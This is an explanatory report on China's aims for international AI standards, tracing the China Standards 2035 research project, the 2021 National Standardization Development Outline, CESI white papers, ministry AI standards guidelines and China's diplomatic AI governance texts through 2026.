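# China's stated aims for international AI standards: China Standards 2035 and the documents that followed

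## From the China Standards 2035 project to the national Outline of 2021

Since 2018, Chinese government bodies have published plans, guidelines, white papers and diplomatic texts on technical standards, many of them about artificial intelligence. These documents are the main public evidence of what China wants from AI standards, at home and in the international bodies that adopt them. China Standards 2035, the best-known name in the field, was a research project that ran from 2018 to 2020. Policy is based on a later document, the National Standardization Development Outline (the Outline), which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in October 2021.

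### Standards and the bodies that adopt them

A technical standard is a published document that sets agreed terms, requirements or test methods, such as the dimensions of a plug, the layout of a data file or the way to measure a speech recogniser's error rate. Most standards are voluntary. China had 39,847 national standards at the end of 2020, of which 2,133 were mandatory, according to *中国标准化发展年度报告（2020）* (2021), the official annual report on standardization. A voluntary standard becomes binding when a law refers to it or a buyer writes it into a contract.

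Companies care who writes standards because standards determine which products work together. A firm whose existing design becomes the standard can sell at once, while its rivals have to redesign their products. If following the standard requires using the firm's patents, the rivals also owe it licence fees. States care too, because World Trade Organization rules require members, with some exceptions, to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. A country that shapes those standards therefore influences its trading partners' import rules.

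Three bodies adopt most of the relevant international standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) admit one national body per country, each with one vote. China's is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). A proposal for new work needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and four or five of them must also commit experts to it. A working group then drafts the standard. The near-final text passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), handles AI. The third body, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), is a United Nations agency whose members are states. Companies can join its study groups, but states decide by consensus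 on texts that touch on regulation.

No country can vote a standard through alone. Countries gain influence before the vote, by proposing the work, supplying drafters, and holding a committee's chair or secretariat. At the end of 2020, China held 75 ISO and IEC secretariats and 75 posts as chair or vice-chair, according to the annual report for 2020.

### Which Chinese documents carry weight

SAC manages China's national standards and belongs to the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), a ministry-level agency. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) directs standards for its own industries, including much of AI, and has a standards think tank, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI). Provinces, industry associations and companies also write standards. *Hierarchical Structure and Prospects of China's Standardization Strategy* (Yi and Hu, 2023)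 describes how the revised Standardization Law of 2017 gave association standards legal status and ended mandatory sector and local standards. According to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*, private-sector experts now do much of the work in the committees for national and sector standards, though state institutions keep the formal lead.

The policy documents come from an equally mixed group of authors, and they differ a good deal in authority.

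| Who issues it | Examples | What it obliges |
|---|---|---|
| Party Central Committee and State Council together; the National People's Congress for five-year plans | The Outline (2021); the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026) | All ministries and provinces have to carry it out |
| Ministries and agencies, often several at once | SAC's yearly work priorities; MIIT's 2024 guidelines for AI standards | Directs the issuing bodies and the offices under them |
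| Institutes and academies | CESI's AI white papers; the China Standards 2035 research | Nothing; it is advice |

Diplomatic texts, such as the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, fall outside this order because they address other governments. The documents within it differ widely in authority. A sentence in a white paper shows what a ministry's researchers thought and perhaps what the ministry was willing to see published, while the same sentence in the Outline would be an instruction to every province.

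### The research project

China's discontent with its small role in international standards predates 2018. In a 2015 plan for reforming standards work, the State Council complained that China had written only 0.5 percent of international standards, according to *「国家標準化発展綱要」（いわゆる「中国標準 2035」）が公表* (2021) by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. Yi and Hu add that the plan had the commercial purpose of promoting Chinese standards abroad so that Chinese products, technology, equipment and services would follow.

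In January 2018 word came that SAC was preparing a national standards strategy with the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the country's highest advisory body in engineering. The academy held the project's opening meeting on 1 March. SESEC, a European-funded office that follows Chinese standards work for the European Union's standards organizations, reported that SAC and its parent ministry of the time (since absorbed into SAMR) had commissioned the study, and that an academy vice-president, Zhao Xiangeng, led it. The researchers had four subjects:

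- the place and goals of a standards strategy;
- China's standards system, its methods and how to evaluate it;
- a standards system to support "high-quality development", the leadership's term for growth that relies less on volume;
- the joint development of civil and military standards.

They were to finish by the end of January 2020 and advise the Party and the State Council.

SESEC (2019) reported that by December 2019 the team had consulted in China and abroad, visiting more than 20 provinces, talking to 100 enterprises and holding discussions with ISO, IEC and the national standards bodies of Germany, the United States, Britain, France and Japan, among others. In their draft, the researchers proposed keeping only the national and association standards among China's five kinds (national, sector, local, association and enterprise). They also recommended that China participate more in drafting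 and revising international standards and align its strategy with those of ISO and IEC.

Ministries and provinces would have lost their own standards under that proposal. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, wrote in October 2021 that they had fiercely resisted the project's recommendations. Wei's *China's National Standardization Development Outline* takes up the point. The national Outline is consistent with that account, since it provides for reforming sector and local standards but keeps both.

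The academy held a meeting to accept the finished work in 2020. Yi and Hu, who work at the state's standardization institute, report that the project involved more than 30 academicians and over 300 experts and produced research reports of over a million Chinese characters. There appears to be no public edition of the final report. China Briefing's *What is the China Standards 2035 Plan*, a guide for foreign businesses published before the Outline, noted that the full text was still unreleased, and Yi and Hu cite no published version three years later. Parts of the research were published. In 2021 the academy's journal ran a set of articles on national standards strategy, at least one of them funded by the project. The lead article, 干, 尹 and colleagues (2021), *支撑高质量发展的标准体系战略研究*, deals with the standards system for high-quality development, the third of the project's subjects.

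The findings passed into policy by a route that SAC set out in March 2020. In its work priorities for the year, *2020年全国标准化工作要点* (2020), SAC ordered a drafting group with members from regions and ministries to write a "national standardization strategy outline". The group was to absorb the project's results fully and then consult widely. SAC also backed a second study by the academy. According to the annual report for 2020, more than 340 experts took part, and one of their topics was a numerical indicator for turning research results into standards, of the kind that the Outline contains.

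Wei compared SAC's 2020 priorities with the Outline and found two notable losses over the eighteen months of drafting. The 2020 priorities included wider common use of military and civil standards, but the Outline has nothing on military-civil integration. The 2020 text also included "soft connectivity of standards" along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Outline instead has a longer, blander passage on cooperation with many regions. The word "strategy" was also dropped from the title.

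No government body ever issued a plan called China Standards 2035, though outside writers often mistake the project for one. China Briefing reported that China was about to release a plan by that name for writing global standards in 5G, the Internet of Things and AI. JETRO called the Outline the "so-called China Standards 2035". The mistake is understandable, because in January 2018 SAC was reported to be using the name for both the research and the strategy document it meant to write. The aims attributed to the supposed plan come either from reports about unpublished advice or from the Outline.

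### What the Outline contains

The Outline is short for a document of its rank, at about 8,000 Chinese characters in 35 numbered items. SESEC's *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021), a full English translation, credits it to the State Council alone. A second translation, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also names the Party Central Committee. This matters because, as Yi and Hu note, the Outline counts as the first strategic programme on standards in the Party centre's name. Item 34 requires provincial governments to include standards work in their performance evaluations.

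Four of the goals for 2025 have numbers:

- a conversion rate above 85 percent, meaning the share of international standards that China has turned into domestic ones;
- an average of under 18 months to develop a national standard;
- standards-related results from over 50 percent of state research projects on shared key technologies and applications;
- more than 50 "national technical standard innovation bases", centres that help turn research into standards.

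CSET translates the third goal as a share of research content. The Chinese wording supports SESEC's reading, that the goal refers to the percentage of projects that yield such results.

Two of these targets required little progress. China already had 47 innovation bases at the end of 2020, according to the annual report for that year, so it needed only three or four more. The conversion rate had passed 80 percent by 2015, up from 38 percent in 2001, according to Zhang (2025), *China's Evolution in International Standardization*, a background paper for the World Bank. The speed target was harder to meet, because the development cycle for national standards was 24 months in 2020. The research target may have been the hardest. In the plan that carries out the Outline for national standards, the *"14th Five-Year" Plan for Promoting the High-Quality Development of the National Standards System*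 (CSET's translation), officials repeated the 85 percent, the 18 months and the 50 bases. For research projects, they wrote only that the share leading to national standards should have "increased significantly".

The Outline's goal for 2035 is a standards system that is better structured, advanced and "internationally compatible", with the market driving the work, the government guiding it and companies as the main participants. It sets no numerical targets for that year. The word "compatible" is modest and ambiguous. China can make its system compatible by adopting international standards or by getting its own standards adopted internationally, and the Outline does not specify which.

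The Outline mentions AI only twice. Item 3 lists it first among three fields for standards research, with quantum information and biotechnology, and item 27 mentions it as a tool for quality management. The Outline sets no separate target for AI and has no passage on AI in international bodies. The ranking in item 3 gave ministries a mandate to work on AI standards, but the Outline left the content of those standards to lower-ranking documents, chiefly the 2024 guidelines.

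Items 22 to 24 of the Outline cover international work. Under item 22, China is to meet its obligations as a member of international bodies, cooperate with Belt and Road countries, hold dialogues with the BRICS and APEC groups, and help develop international standards in fields such as climate change, clean water, green finance and the "digital domain". It is also to help developing countries use standards. Under item 23, which concerns trade, officials should compare Chinese and foreign standards, adopt international ones, seek mutual recognition, and translate Chinese standards for commodities and for construction contracts abroad. Item 24 links domestic and international standards work. Companies should lead the international work under government guidance, foreign-invested firms may take part in Chinese standard-setting according to law, and China should support specialised international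 standards organizations that want to settle there.

The Outline aims for China both to adopt international standards and to help shape them, but only the first aim has a numerical target, the rate at which international standards are converted into Chinese ones. The Outline sets no quota of international standards for China to lead and no target for committee chairs or secretariats.

### What an 85 percent conversion rate measures

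Suppose that international bodies have published 100 standards suitable for China in some field, and that China has 400 domestic standards in that field, 85 of them converted from the international ones. The conversion rate is 85 percent, because 85 of the 100 international standards have been converted, but only about 21 percent of the Chinese standards (85 of 400) derive from international ones. The other 315 could differ entirely from foreign practice without changing the conversion rate.

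People close to the policy have blurred the two definitions. Wei reports that Zhao Xiangeng, the project's leader, described the target as integrating 85 percent of China's domestic standards with international standards. The Carnegie analysts, as Wei summarises them, also described it as a share of domestic standards. That reading would require China to rewrite its standards on an enormous scale, whereas the definition in the Outline's text required a rise of a few percentage points in a rate that was already high.

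The rate also does not measure how faithful a conversion is, since a domestic standard can make technical changes to an international text and still count as an adoption. It does not show whether companies use the resulting standard, or distinguish foreign ideas from Chinese ones. According to the annual report for 2020, Chinese experts led the work on a standard for describing banking products that ISO published that September, and its drafters worked from an existing Chinese national standard. When China converts such a standard, the rate rises even though China has taken in no foreign ideas. The Carnegie analysts advised readers to put little weight on the number, because officials can adjust what counts as international and as aligned. Their warning about precision is fair, but the direction of the measure is still informative, since the leadership chose to hold its officials to adopting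 international standards.

### The 2025 results and the 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2024, eighteen bodies, including SAMR, MIIT and the central bank, signed an action plan for carrying out the Outline in 2024 and 2025, SAMR's *贯彻实施《国家标准化发展纲要》行动计划（2024—2025年）* (2024). In February 2026 SAMR announced that the overall conversion rate had reached 88.9 percent by the end of 2025, which met the target, according to China Daily's *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (2026). Officials had already reported a rate of more than 90 percent in 2022, but it covered only "key areas", according to Cheng's *Conversion rate of China's standards to international standards in key areas* (2022), so the two figures should be compared with care. China Daily gives no rate for AI. It also gives no results for development time, research projects or innovation bases, so it is unclear whether China met those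 three targets, though the one for bases should have been easy to meet.

At the same briefing, SAMR also announced results for China's contributions to international standards, for which the Outline had set no target. China led 285 international standards in 2025, up 26.7 percent from the year before, and submitted 505 proposals for new ones in fields that included AI. The totals for the whole five years are less certain, because SESEC's *Major Outcomes of China's International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan* gives both 1,079 and 532 as the number of international standards China led in the period, without explaining the difference.

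The Party's Central Committee issues proposals for each five-year plan, which the government then develops into a full plan for the National People's Congress. JETRO noted that the plan for 2021 to 2025, which came out seven months before the Outline, already had standards "going out" into the world along with Chinese products, services, technologies and brands. Both themes that Wei had found missing from the Outline return in the October 2025 proposals for the next plan, so their absence in 2021 evidently did not mean that the leadership had given them up. SESEC's *12 Items Related to Standards in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* lists "soft connectivity" of rules and standards with Belt and Road countries, and compatibility between military and civilian standards.

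The finished 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026. Its opening chapter declares the main objectives of the previous plan "accomplished with success" but gives no figure for standards in its list of achievements, according to EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from an EU-China legal project. The state's standardization institute counted 48 provisions on standards in the new plan, according to SESEC's *China Charts 15th Five-Year Plan, Prioritizing Tech, Green Growth, and Opening Up*. By SESEC's summary, the government still aims to make domestic and international standards more compatible, and also wants to promote Chinese standards overseas. It also seeks mutual recognition of standards for energy efficiency and carbon footprints. The additions for AI are mostly practical: standards for pooling and dispatching computing power, better data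 standards, and faster construction of the text and data collections that developers use to train models.

The open support for using Chinese standards overseas is the larger change from the Outline, although the 2015 reform plan and the previous five-year plan had both pointed in that direction. SESEC reports that eight railway projects abroad, including the Jakarta–Bandung high-speed line in Indonesia, apply Chinese standards. Such projects can adopt Chinese standards through their contracts, without a vote at ISO or IEC, and they don't change the conversion rate.

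## The industrial aim: AI standards that strengthen Chinese companies

The Outline says little about the content of AI standards, which is covered mostly in five other documents: two white papers by CESI, from 2018 and 2021, and three policy texts that groups of ministries and agencies issued in 2020, 2023 and 2024. These documents argue for AI standards mainly on industrial grounds, saying that standards will help Chinese companies turn research into products, make those products work together and, later, sell them abroad.

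### CESI's case in 2018

CESI published its first AI white paper in January 2018, three months after SC 42 was formed. A department of SAC guided the work. In *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) list 30 contributing organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and the Chinese subsidiaries of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. They also note the absence of civil society groups like those leading similar discussions in the United States.

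In the preface, CESI (2018) called standards the "commanding heights of industry competition". It argued that work on AI standards was in its infancy everywhere, so China was starting from roughly the same point as other countries and could take the lead if it moved fast. CESI was less confident about China's AI technology. In a chapter available in English in Ding's *Translation* (2018), it credited China with breakthroughs in speech recognition, visual recognition and Chinese text processing, but said the country was well behind the leaders in core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips.

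Together these two judgements are a reason to move quickly, since a country that is behind in chips can still get into standards-setting early. But a committee can only standardise techniques that somebody already has, and a country short of core algorithms has fewer to offer. Ding and colleagues expected Chinese contributions to concentrate on products, services and applications, where firms such as Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek had experience.

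CESI gave four practical reasons for AI standards. They speed up the move from research to sale, give testers a measure of quality, protect users and keep the market open. On the last point, CESI complained that industry giants were tying users to their own deep-learning frameworks, the software developers use to build and train models. A common standard would let products from different makers work together. American companies made the leading frameworks at the time, so such a standard would also have made it easier for Chinese frameworks to compete.

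The white paper discusses safety, ethics and privacy at length. CESI reasoned that people can build AI anywhere without expensive infrastructure, so the controls used for nuclear technology would not work, and regulators would have to ensure that AI systems met ethical requirements. It proposed principles on human interests, liability and transparency, and another that balanced companies' duties against their right to keep trade secrets. It also warned that government departments might misuse personal data. Part of the motive was commercial, because CESI held that AI could develop only if the public trusted it. But CESI also wanted China to promote universal principles and standards for AI safety through international cooperation, which goes beyond the interests of Chinese firms.

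CESI took the white paper to SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018. Ding and colleagues report that CESI's vice-president, Sun Wenlong, led a large delegation of officials, companies and academics. The Chinese side proposed work on representing neural networks, compressing models and organising knowledge in machine-readable form. A CESI official, Liu Yuli, became convener of a study group on computational approaches. One Chinese article celebrated the post as a gain in China's "right to speak" (话语权), a common official phrase for the standing to shape international discussion.

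The American National Standards Institute won a contest for SC 42's secretariat, a more powerful post than the chair. Ding and colleagues saw it as a consolation of sorts for China that Beijing was chosen to host the first meeting and Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, was chosen as chair. Diab's case shows how hard it is to measure national influence by counting posts, since ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee above SC 42, lists him under the United States.

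### Policy in 2020, further advice in 2021

SAC and four other bodies turned AI standards into formal policy in July 2020, with SAC's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020). The others were the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the science ministry and MIIT. They divided AI standards into eight parts:

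- basic standards, such as terminology;
- supporting technology, such as cloud computing and sensors;
- software and hardware platforms, including chips;
- general techniques, such as machine learning;
- techniques for particular fields, such as speech and computer vision;
- products and services;
- industry applications;
- security and ethics.

The guidelines covered applications in 16 fields, from manufacturing and farming to public security, courts and video games. By 2021 officials were to settle the overall design of the standards system and complete preliminary research on more than 20 key standards. By 2023 they were to have a platform for testing the standards and a first version of the system, with priority for data, algorithms, systems and services. None of these goals concerned international standards. The guidelines instructed officials to start from domestic demand "while also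 considering the international picture", and to deepen exchanges with other countries.

A year later, CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021) counted 215 Chinese AI standards, including those still at the planning stage. It reported large gaps in the industry's underlying technology, few applications that made money, and AI chips with incompatible instruction sets. One of the ten standards CESI wanted soonest would specify how a deep-learning framework connects to chips from different makers. CESI expected this to help Chinese software and hardware work together, which would be useful even if no other country adopted the standard.

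The chapter on international bodies mostly lists their projects. CESI listed 31 in SC 42, eight of which had produced a published document. It credited only one initiative to China, a working group on affective computing (software that detects or responds to emotion), which China had promoted in July 2020 in a different subcommittee, for user interfaces. In the last of its five sets of recommendations, CESI proposed that Chinese companies and institutes help draft and revise international standards, and that the state support Chinese experts as secretaries and conveners to strengthen China's right to speak.

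The fourth set concerned de facto standards, which companies follow because everyone else does, without a vote at ISO or IEC. CESI called such a standard the "assassin's mace" of industrial competition, an idiom for a decisive weapon. One example was ONNX, a file format that Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon released in 2017 so that developers could move a model from one framework to another. Huawei, Intel and Nvidia supported it. CESI wanted China to create such standards through open-source communities, large infrastructure projects, training and product certification.

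### The 2023 plan and the 2024 Guidelines

In August 2023, MIIT, SAC, the science ministry and the energy administration issued the *Implementation Plan of Standardization for Emerging Industries (2023-2035)*, which covers eight emerging industries and nine "future" ones. It includes AI under information technology, one of the emerging industries, and lists generative AI as a future industry of its own, alongside humanoid robots and quantum information. The 2025 targets for all these industries together included over 2,000 new national and sector standards, a conversion rate above 90 percent in key areas, and participation in more than 300 international standards.

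The plan also calls for strengthening the idea that top enterprises focus on standards. This recalls a popular Chinese saying, quoted by Ding and colleagues, that ranks companies that write standards first, those that develop technology second, and those that only manufacture goods last. Large firms are to lead and smaller ones to take part. Officials are also to prepare foreign-language versions of Chinese standards to help Chinese technology, products, projects and services "go global".

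AI received a plan of its own in mid-2024, with MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). MIIT issued the 2024 Guidelines with the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and SAC. (The summary in SESEC's *China Issues the Revised AI Standard System* leaves out the commission.) SAC had headed the list of issuers in 2020; now MIIT did, and the science ministry was no longer among them. The word "industry" also entered the title. The new system has seven parts:

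- **Basic standards:** terminology, reference architecture, testing, management and sustainability.
- **Basic support:** data, chips, sensors, computing centres and development frameworks.
- **Key technologies:** twelve fields. For large models, the standards are to cover training, inference (running a trained model), deployment and the evaluation of generated content. For agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, they are to cover the splitting of tasks, data interfaces and agreement among several agents.
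- **Products and services:** robots, vehicles, mobile devices, digital humans and services such as access to models over a network.
- **"New-style industrialization":** AI in manufacturing, from design and pilot testing to production, marketing and management.
- **Industry applications:** eleven fields, including cities, farming, finance, education and healthcare. Public security and courts, which had their own entries in 2020, are no longer on the list.
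- **Safety and governance:** the security of data, algorithms and models, labels for AI-generated content, and methods to assess ethical risk, fairness and explainability.

The goals for 2026 are over 50 new national and industry standards, over 1,000 companies engaged in promoting and applying standards, and participation in at least 20 international standards. The second goal is vague about what the companies would do. In CSET's translation, they carry out the promotion themselves, whereas SESEC understood the number as companies attending publicity sessions that the authorities usually organise. Officials could meet SESEC's version of the target with a few large conferences.

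MIIT's January 2024 draft had the same three numbers, plus a requirement that at least 60 percent of certain research and development projects produce standards. The 60 percent figure also appears in the 2023 plan. The final text requires only that the link between standards and innovation keep growing stronger. Officials had already softened a similar target in their plan for carrying out the Outline, so they may have found such goals hard to meet or measure.

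The largest addition to the draft was a part on new-style industrialization, the leadership's term for upgrading manufacturing. The draft had treated smart manufacturing as one application among many. The draft also said that a national working group for AI standards would guide companies and institutes, under SAC and MIIT, but the final text mentions only "technical organizations" in general. At about the same time, SESEC reports, MIIT published a plan for its own committee on AI sector standards, with a secretariat at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology instead of CESI.

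### How little of the 2024 Guidelines concerns work abroad

The 2024 Guidelines use 38 numbered items and a list of application fields to describe the standards China needs. Neither the items nor the three support measures at the end, which cover organisation, training and publicity, mention international work. The subject appears only in one goal, one principle, a citation of the Initiative and a few phrases about internationalization. Under the principle, Chinese companies and public institutions should take part in international standardization and write standards jointly with firms in the global production chain. The wording is almost identical in the draft.

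The 2024 Guidelines set a target of 20 international standards for China to participate in, but no target for how many it should lead. A country participates in a standard when its experts attend the meetings and comment on drafts, even if others proposed the work and wrote most of the text. Leading a project means proposing it, finding other countries to support it and steering the draft. China could therefore reach 20 without leading any. The 2023 plan's target of 300 also counts participation.

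| Document | Standing | Main wording on international work |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2018 | Advice from CESI | Seize the "commanding heights" of standards; cooperate on universal safety standards |
| Guidelines, 2020 | Policy of five bodies | Consider the international picture; deepen exchanges |
| White paper, 2021 | Advice from CESI | Win posts for Chinese experts; strengthen the "right to speak" |
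| Emerging-industries plan, 2023 | Policy of four bodies | Participate in over 300 standards by 2025, across all the industries |
| Guidelines, 2024 | Policy of four bodies | Participate in at least 20 AI standards by 2026 |

The competitive language about other countries comes mostly from CESI, and the policy texts are milder. This difference has more to do with who was writing than with any cooling of China's ambitions after 2021. As a think tank, CESI has reason to stress urgency because it is asking ministries for attention and money. Ministries have reason to set targets they can reach because their superiors may judge them on the results. The mild wording is therefore weak evidence of modest ambition, though it does show what officials had to deliver.

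The 2024 edition still appears to be current. CSET had seen no 2025 edition when it published its translation in October 2025, and SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) mentions no replacement. The goals expire at the end of 2026, so a new edition would be timely.

### Priorities in 2026

That Standards Week, which ran from 29 May to 9 June, drew over 2,000 people from government, research and industry. SAC's administrator, Deng Zhiyong, and an MIIT vice-minister, Xiong Jijun, set out the committee's priorities for the new five-year plan. Both wanted research on standards to start earlier and revisions to go faster in AI and other emerging industries. The main subjects included AI agents and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls robots and other physical machines.

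The clearest statement on work abroad concerned AI agents. An MIIT official told the session that the industry was entering a critical period for large-scale use, and called on the committee to align with international standards and promote Chinese ones globally. Participants also reviewed a new series of documents with common rules for how agents from different organisations work together. These national guidance documents are voluntary, but SESEC advised foreign companies to take them seriously because such documents increasingly serve as first versions of formal national standards and could later become conditions for entering the Chinese market.

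In another session, MIIT officials met Huawei, ZTE, the chip designer Moore Threads and others to discuss CLink, a set of protocols for fast links between computing chips. The group said its aim was an "autonomous and controllable" computing infrastructure, the usual official phrase for less dependence on foreign suppliers. With common protocols, a data centre could more easily combine chips from several Chinese makers. This standard serves mainly to protect Chinese industry from a loss of supply.

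### From a company's technique to a foreign market

Together, the proposals in the five documents suggest how standards are supposed to help companies abroad, though no single document sets out the whole process. Suppose a Chinese chip maker has found a good way to connect its chips to several deep-learning frameworks.

1. The company takes its method to a Chinese standards committee. For most AI subjects this is the national mirror committee to SC 42, the domestic group that prepares China's contributions, with its secretariat at CESI, as SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) notes. According to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025), the committee had 27 working groups and 602 member companies in July 2025.
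2. The committee turns the method into a national standard. Chinese framework developers support it, and buyers start to ask for it.
3. Chinese experts propose the same content to an international body. The mirror committee recruits experts for SC 42, and in SESEC's *Plenary Meeting of SACTC28SC42 for AI* (2024) a CESI director, Fan Kefeng, speaks of contributing to international standards on the basis of China's needs.
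4. Once the standard is international, the company's chips already comply and foreign rivals have to adapt, perhaps paying royalties as well. Ding and colleagues see such royalties as a reason for China's interest in AI standards, and point to 5G as the model.

SESEC's *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024) describes a Chinese industry alliance that has published association, sector and international standards for testing large models, all connected with its "Fangsheng" benchmark. The example shows that related work can appear at all three levels, but not that any company sold more as a result.

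The route can fail at each step. The 602 member companies are often competitors, and a standard that satisfies many of them will include less of any one firm's technique. Foreign firms may also be involved, as Microsoft and IBM were when they contributed to the 2021 white paper through their Chinese subsidiaries. CESI itself warned that the needs of the AI market might change quickly, and a committee can finish a standard after companies no longer need it.

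Abroad, the proposal needs experts and votes from other countries, whose companies will resist a text that favours a Chinese rival. Even if a standard is adopted, it is usually voluntary, and developers may prefer a de facto standard such as ONNX. ISO, IEC and ITU also require companies to license patents included in a standard on reasonable terms, which limits what a company can charge or whom it can exclude.

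Much of SC 42's work offers little to license. The projects that CESI listed in 2021 include vocabulary, use cases, risk management, and a standard for how organisations should manage AI. A country that shapes these standards can influence how others think about AI and how auditors judge it, but they contain no chip interface that rivals would have to copy. Patents matter more in standards for compression, data formats and connections between devices.

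The gains are most secure at the second step because it doesn't need foreign consent. Compatible chips, common tests and shared data formats can make Chinese companies more productive even if SC 42 never considers them. That would explain why the ministries wrote much more about standards at home than abroad.

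## The diplomatic aim: AI standards agreed among all states

When Chinese leaders speak to other governments about AI, they emphasize fairness between countries and say little about the competitiveness of Chinese companies. They set out this position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 (the Initiative), an action plan of July 2025, two further plans of July 2026 and the founding agreement of a new body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Most of this material concerns general governance, namely laws, ethics, security and aid to poorer countries. Only a few sentences cover technical standards, though they have become more specific since 2023.

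### The case China makes

China argues that AI's benefits and risks cross borders, so no government can manage them alone. From this it infers that every country, whatever its size, strength or political system, has an equal right to develop AI and should have an equal say in its rules. In practice most countries have little say. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, complains that developing countries are badly under-represented and that governance is fragmented while the technology advances quickly. China proposes making the United Nations the main forum, since nearly every state belongs to it, and helping poorer countries acquire the skills to take part.

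For the same reason, China opposes exclusive groups of states and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. It doesn't name a country, but the description fits the export controls on advanced chips that the United States introduced in October 2022 and tightened the day before the Initiative appeared.

Chinese leaders often sum up their case by calling AI an "international public good". Economists define a public good as something that people can't be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish, such as the light from a lighthouse. An openly published AI model comes close to meeting this definition, but a data centre doesn't, because its capacity is limited and its owner can turn people away. The phrase makes more sense as a goal, and the Chinese wording supports that reading. In the Chinese text of the 2025 action plan, AI "can be" (可以是) such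 a good, but the official English version omits the qualification. In Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026), Xi Jinping says that AI "should be" one.

The complaint about unequal voice has some merit when applied to standards. A country with few AI engineers has an equal vote at ISO and IEC but can supply few of the experts who draft the standards. Ministers from developing countries raised the issue of unequal voice at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Minette Libom Li Likeng, Cameroon's minister of posts and telecommunications, said that global governance must not marginalise developing countries, according to Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026). The ministers were guests at a Chinese event, and the account comes from a Chinese trade newspaper, so their remarks show that China's argument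 has some support among developing countries, but not how much.

### The Initiative of October 2023

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, at the third Belt and Road Forum. Two years later, China submitted the text to a UN panel on science and technology, together with the main documents that followed it (China, 2025).

The Initiative has a preamble and eleven recommendations. Several recommendations concern relations between states, including that countries supplying AI products abroad should respect the buyer's sovereignty and laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. Others say that AI systems should remain under human control, protect privacy, avoid discrimination and undergo ethical review. China also wants a system for testing AI according to its level of risk. The last recommendation is to give developing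 countries more representation and voice, with equal rights, opportunities and rules for all.

The word "standards" occurs once, in the preamble, where China calls on countries to develop governance frameworks, "norms and standards based on broad consensus". The Chinese term, 标准规范, can cover technical standards, codes of conduct and official specifications. None of the eleven recommendations mentions technical standards, and the text does not refer to ISO, IEC or ITU. The recommendation on risk testing comes closest, because testers in different countries need an agreed method to compare results.

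In the Initiative, China supports discussions within the UN framework about setting up an institution to govern AI. It does not propose powers for that institution or indicate whether the institution would write standards.

China also wanted consensus to develop gradually and with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Common technical standards could fit this condition well. For example, governments could agree on a way to measure how often a chatbot produces prohibited content, while each decided for itself what to prohibit.

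### From a phrase to a point of its own

Two documents from 2024 added a little to this aim. The Shanghai Declaration, which the World AI Conference issued in July, favoured sharing technologies and standards as industries such as manufacturing, logistics and mining adopt AI. In September, China published a plan for building AI capacity in developing countries. The Chinese text of the plan supports a globally interoperable framework for assessing AI security risks, with accompanying standards, under the UN and with regard for developing countries' interests.

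Taken literally, that wording would leave risk standards to ITU, which is a UN agency, or to a new UN body. It would bypass SC 42, because its parent bodies, ISO and IEC, are not UN agencies.

The World AI Conference adopted the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, as an outcome document on 26 July. Point 8 of the plan's 13 points covers standards and norms. It calls for more dialogue among national standards bodies and for industry to help speed up the writing and revision of technical standards in "key areas such as security, industry and ethics". It names ITU, ISO and IEC as the international organizations concerned. It also calls for more inclusive and interoperable standards and the removal of algorithmic bias.

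The three priority areas cover nearly all AI standards, so they give much less direction than the 2024 Guidelines. The commitment to existing bodies is more informative, and it is firmer in Chinese. The English version supports the "role" of the three organizations, but the Chinese verb, 依托, means that countries are to rely on them or work through them to produce the standards.

Under point 4 of the plan, countries should also build a unified system of standards for computing power, and under point 7 they should jointly set standards for AI's use of energy and water. The English text of point 10, on safety, uses the word "standards" twice, but the Chinese term is 规范, a vaguer word for norms or specifications. Under point 12, leading AI countries should help build platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. This would require a good deal of work on standards, since a government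 can hardly accept a foreign safety test without knowing how the tester carried it out.

The plan is not binding. Participants from 73 countries and regions attended the conference, but the plan does not list any states that agreed to it. It is still good evidence of China's position, because China submitted the whole plan to the UN panel as its own contribution.

### Two plans from July 2026

At the following year's conference, on 17 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments released an action plan for AI cooperation and development. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists the plan's eight areas: data, computing power, ecosystems, industrial applications, talent, rules and standards, governance, and ethics.

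The initiative on rules and standards proposes "collaborative mechanisms" for aligning standards, according to Fudan University. It is also meant to make national systems of AI standards more inclusive and interoperable, and to coordinate countries' development strategies, governance frameworks and technical standards. A mechanism goes beyond the dialogue of 2025 because it implies regular meetings and some agreed procedure. But neither Fudan University nor Xinhua says who would belong to the mechanisms, or how they would relate to ISO, IEC and ITU.

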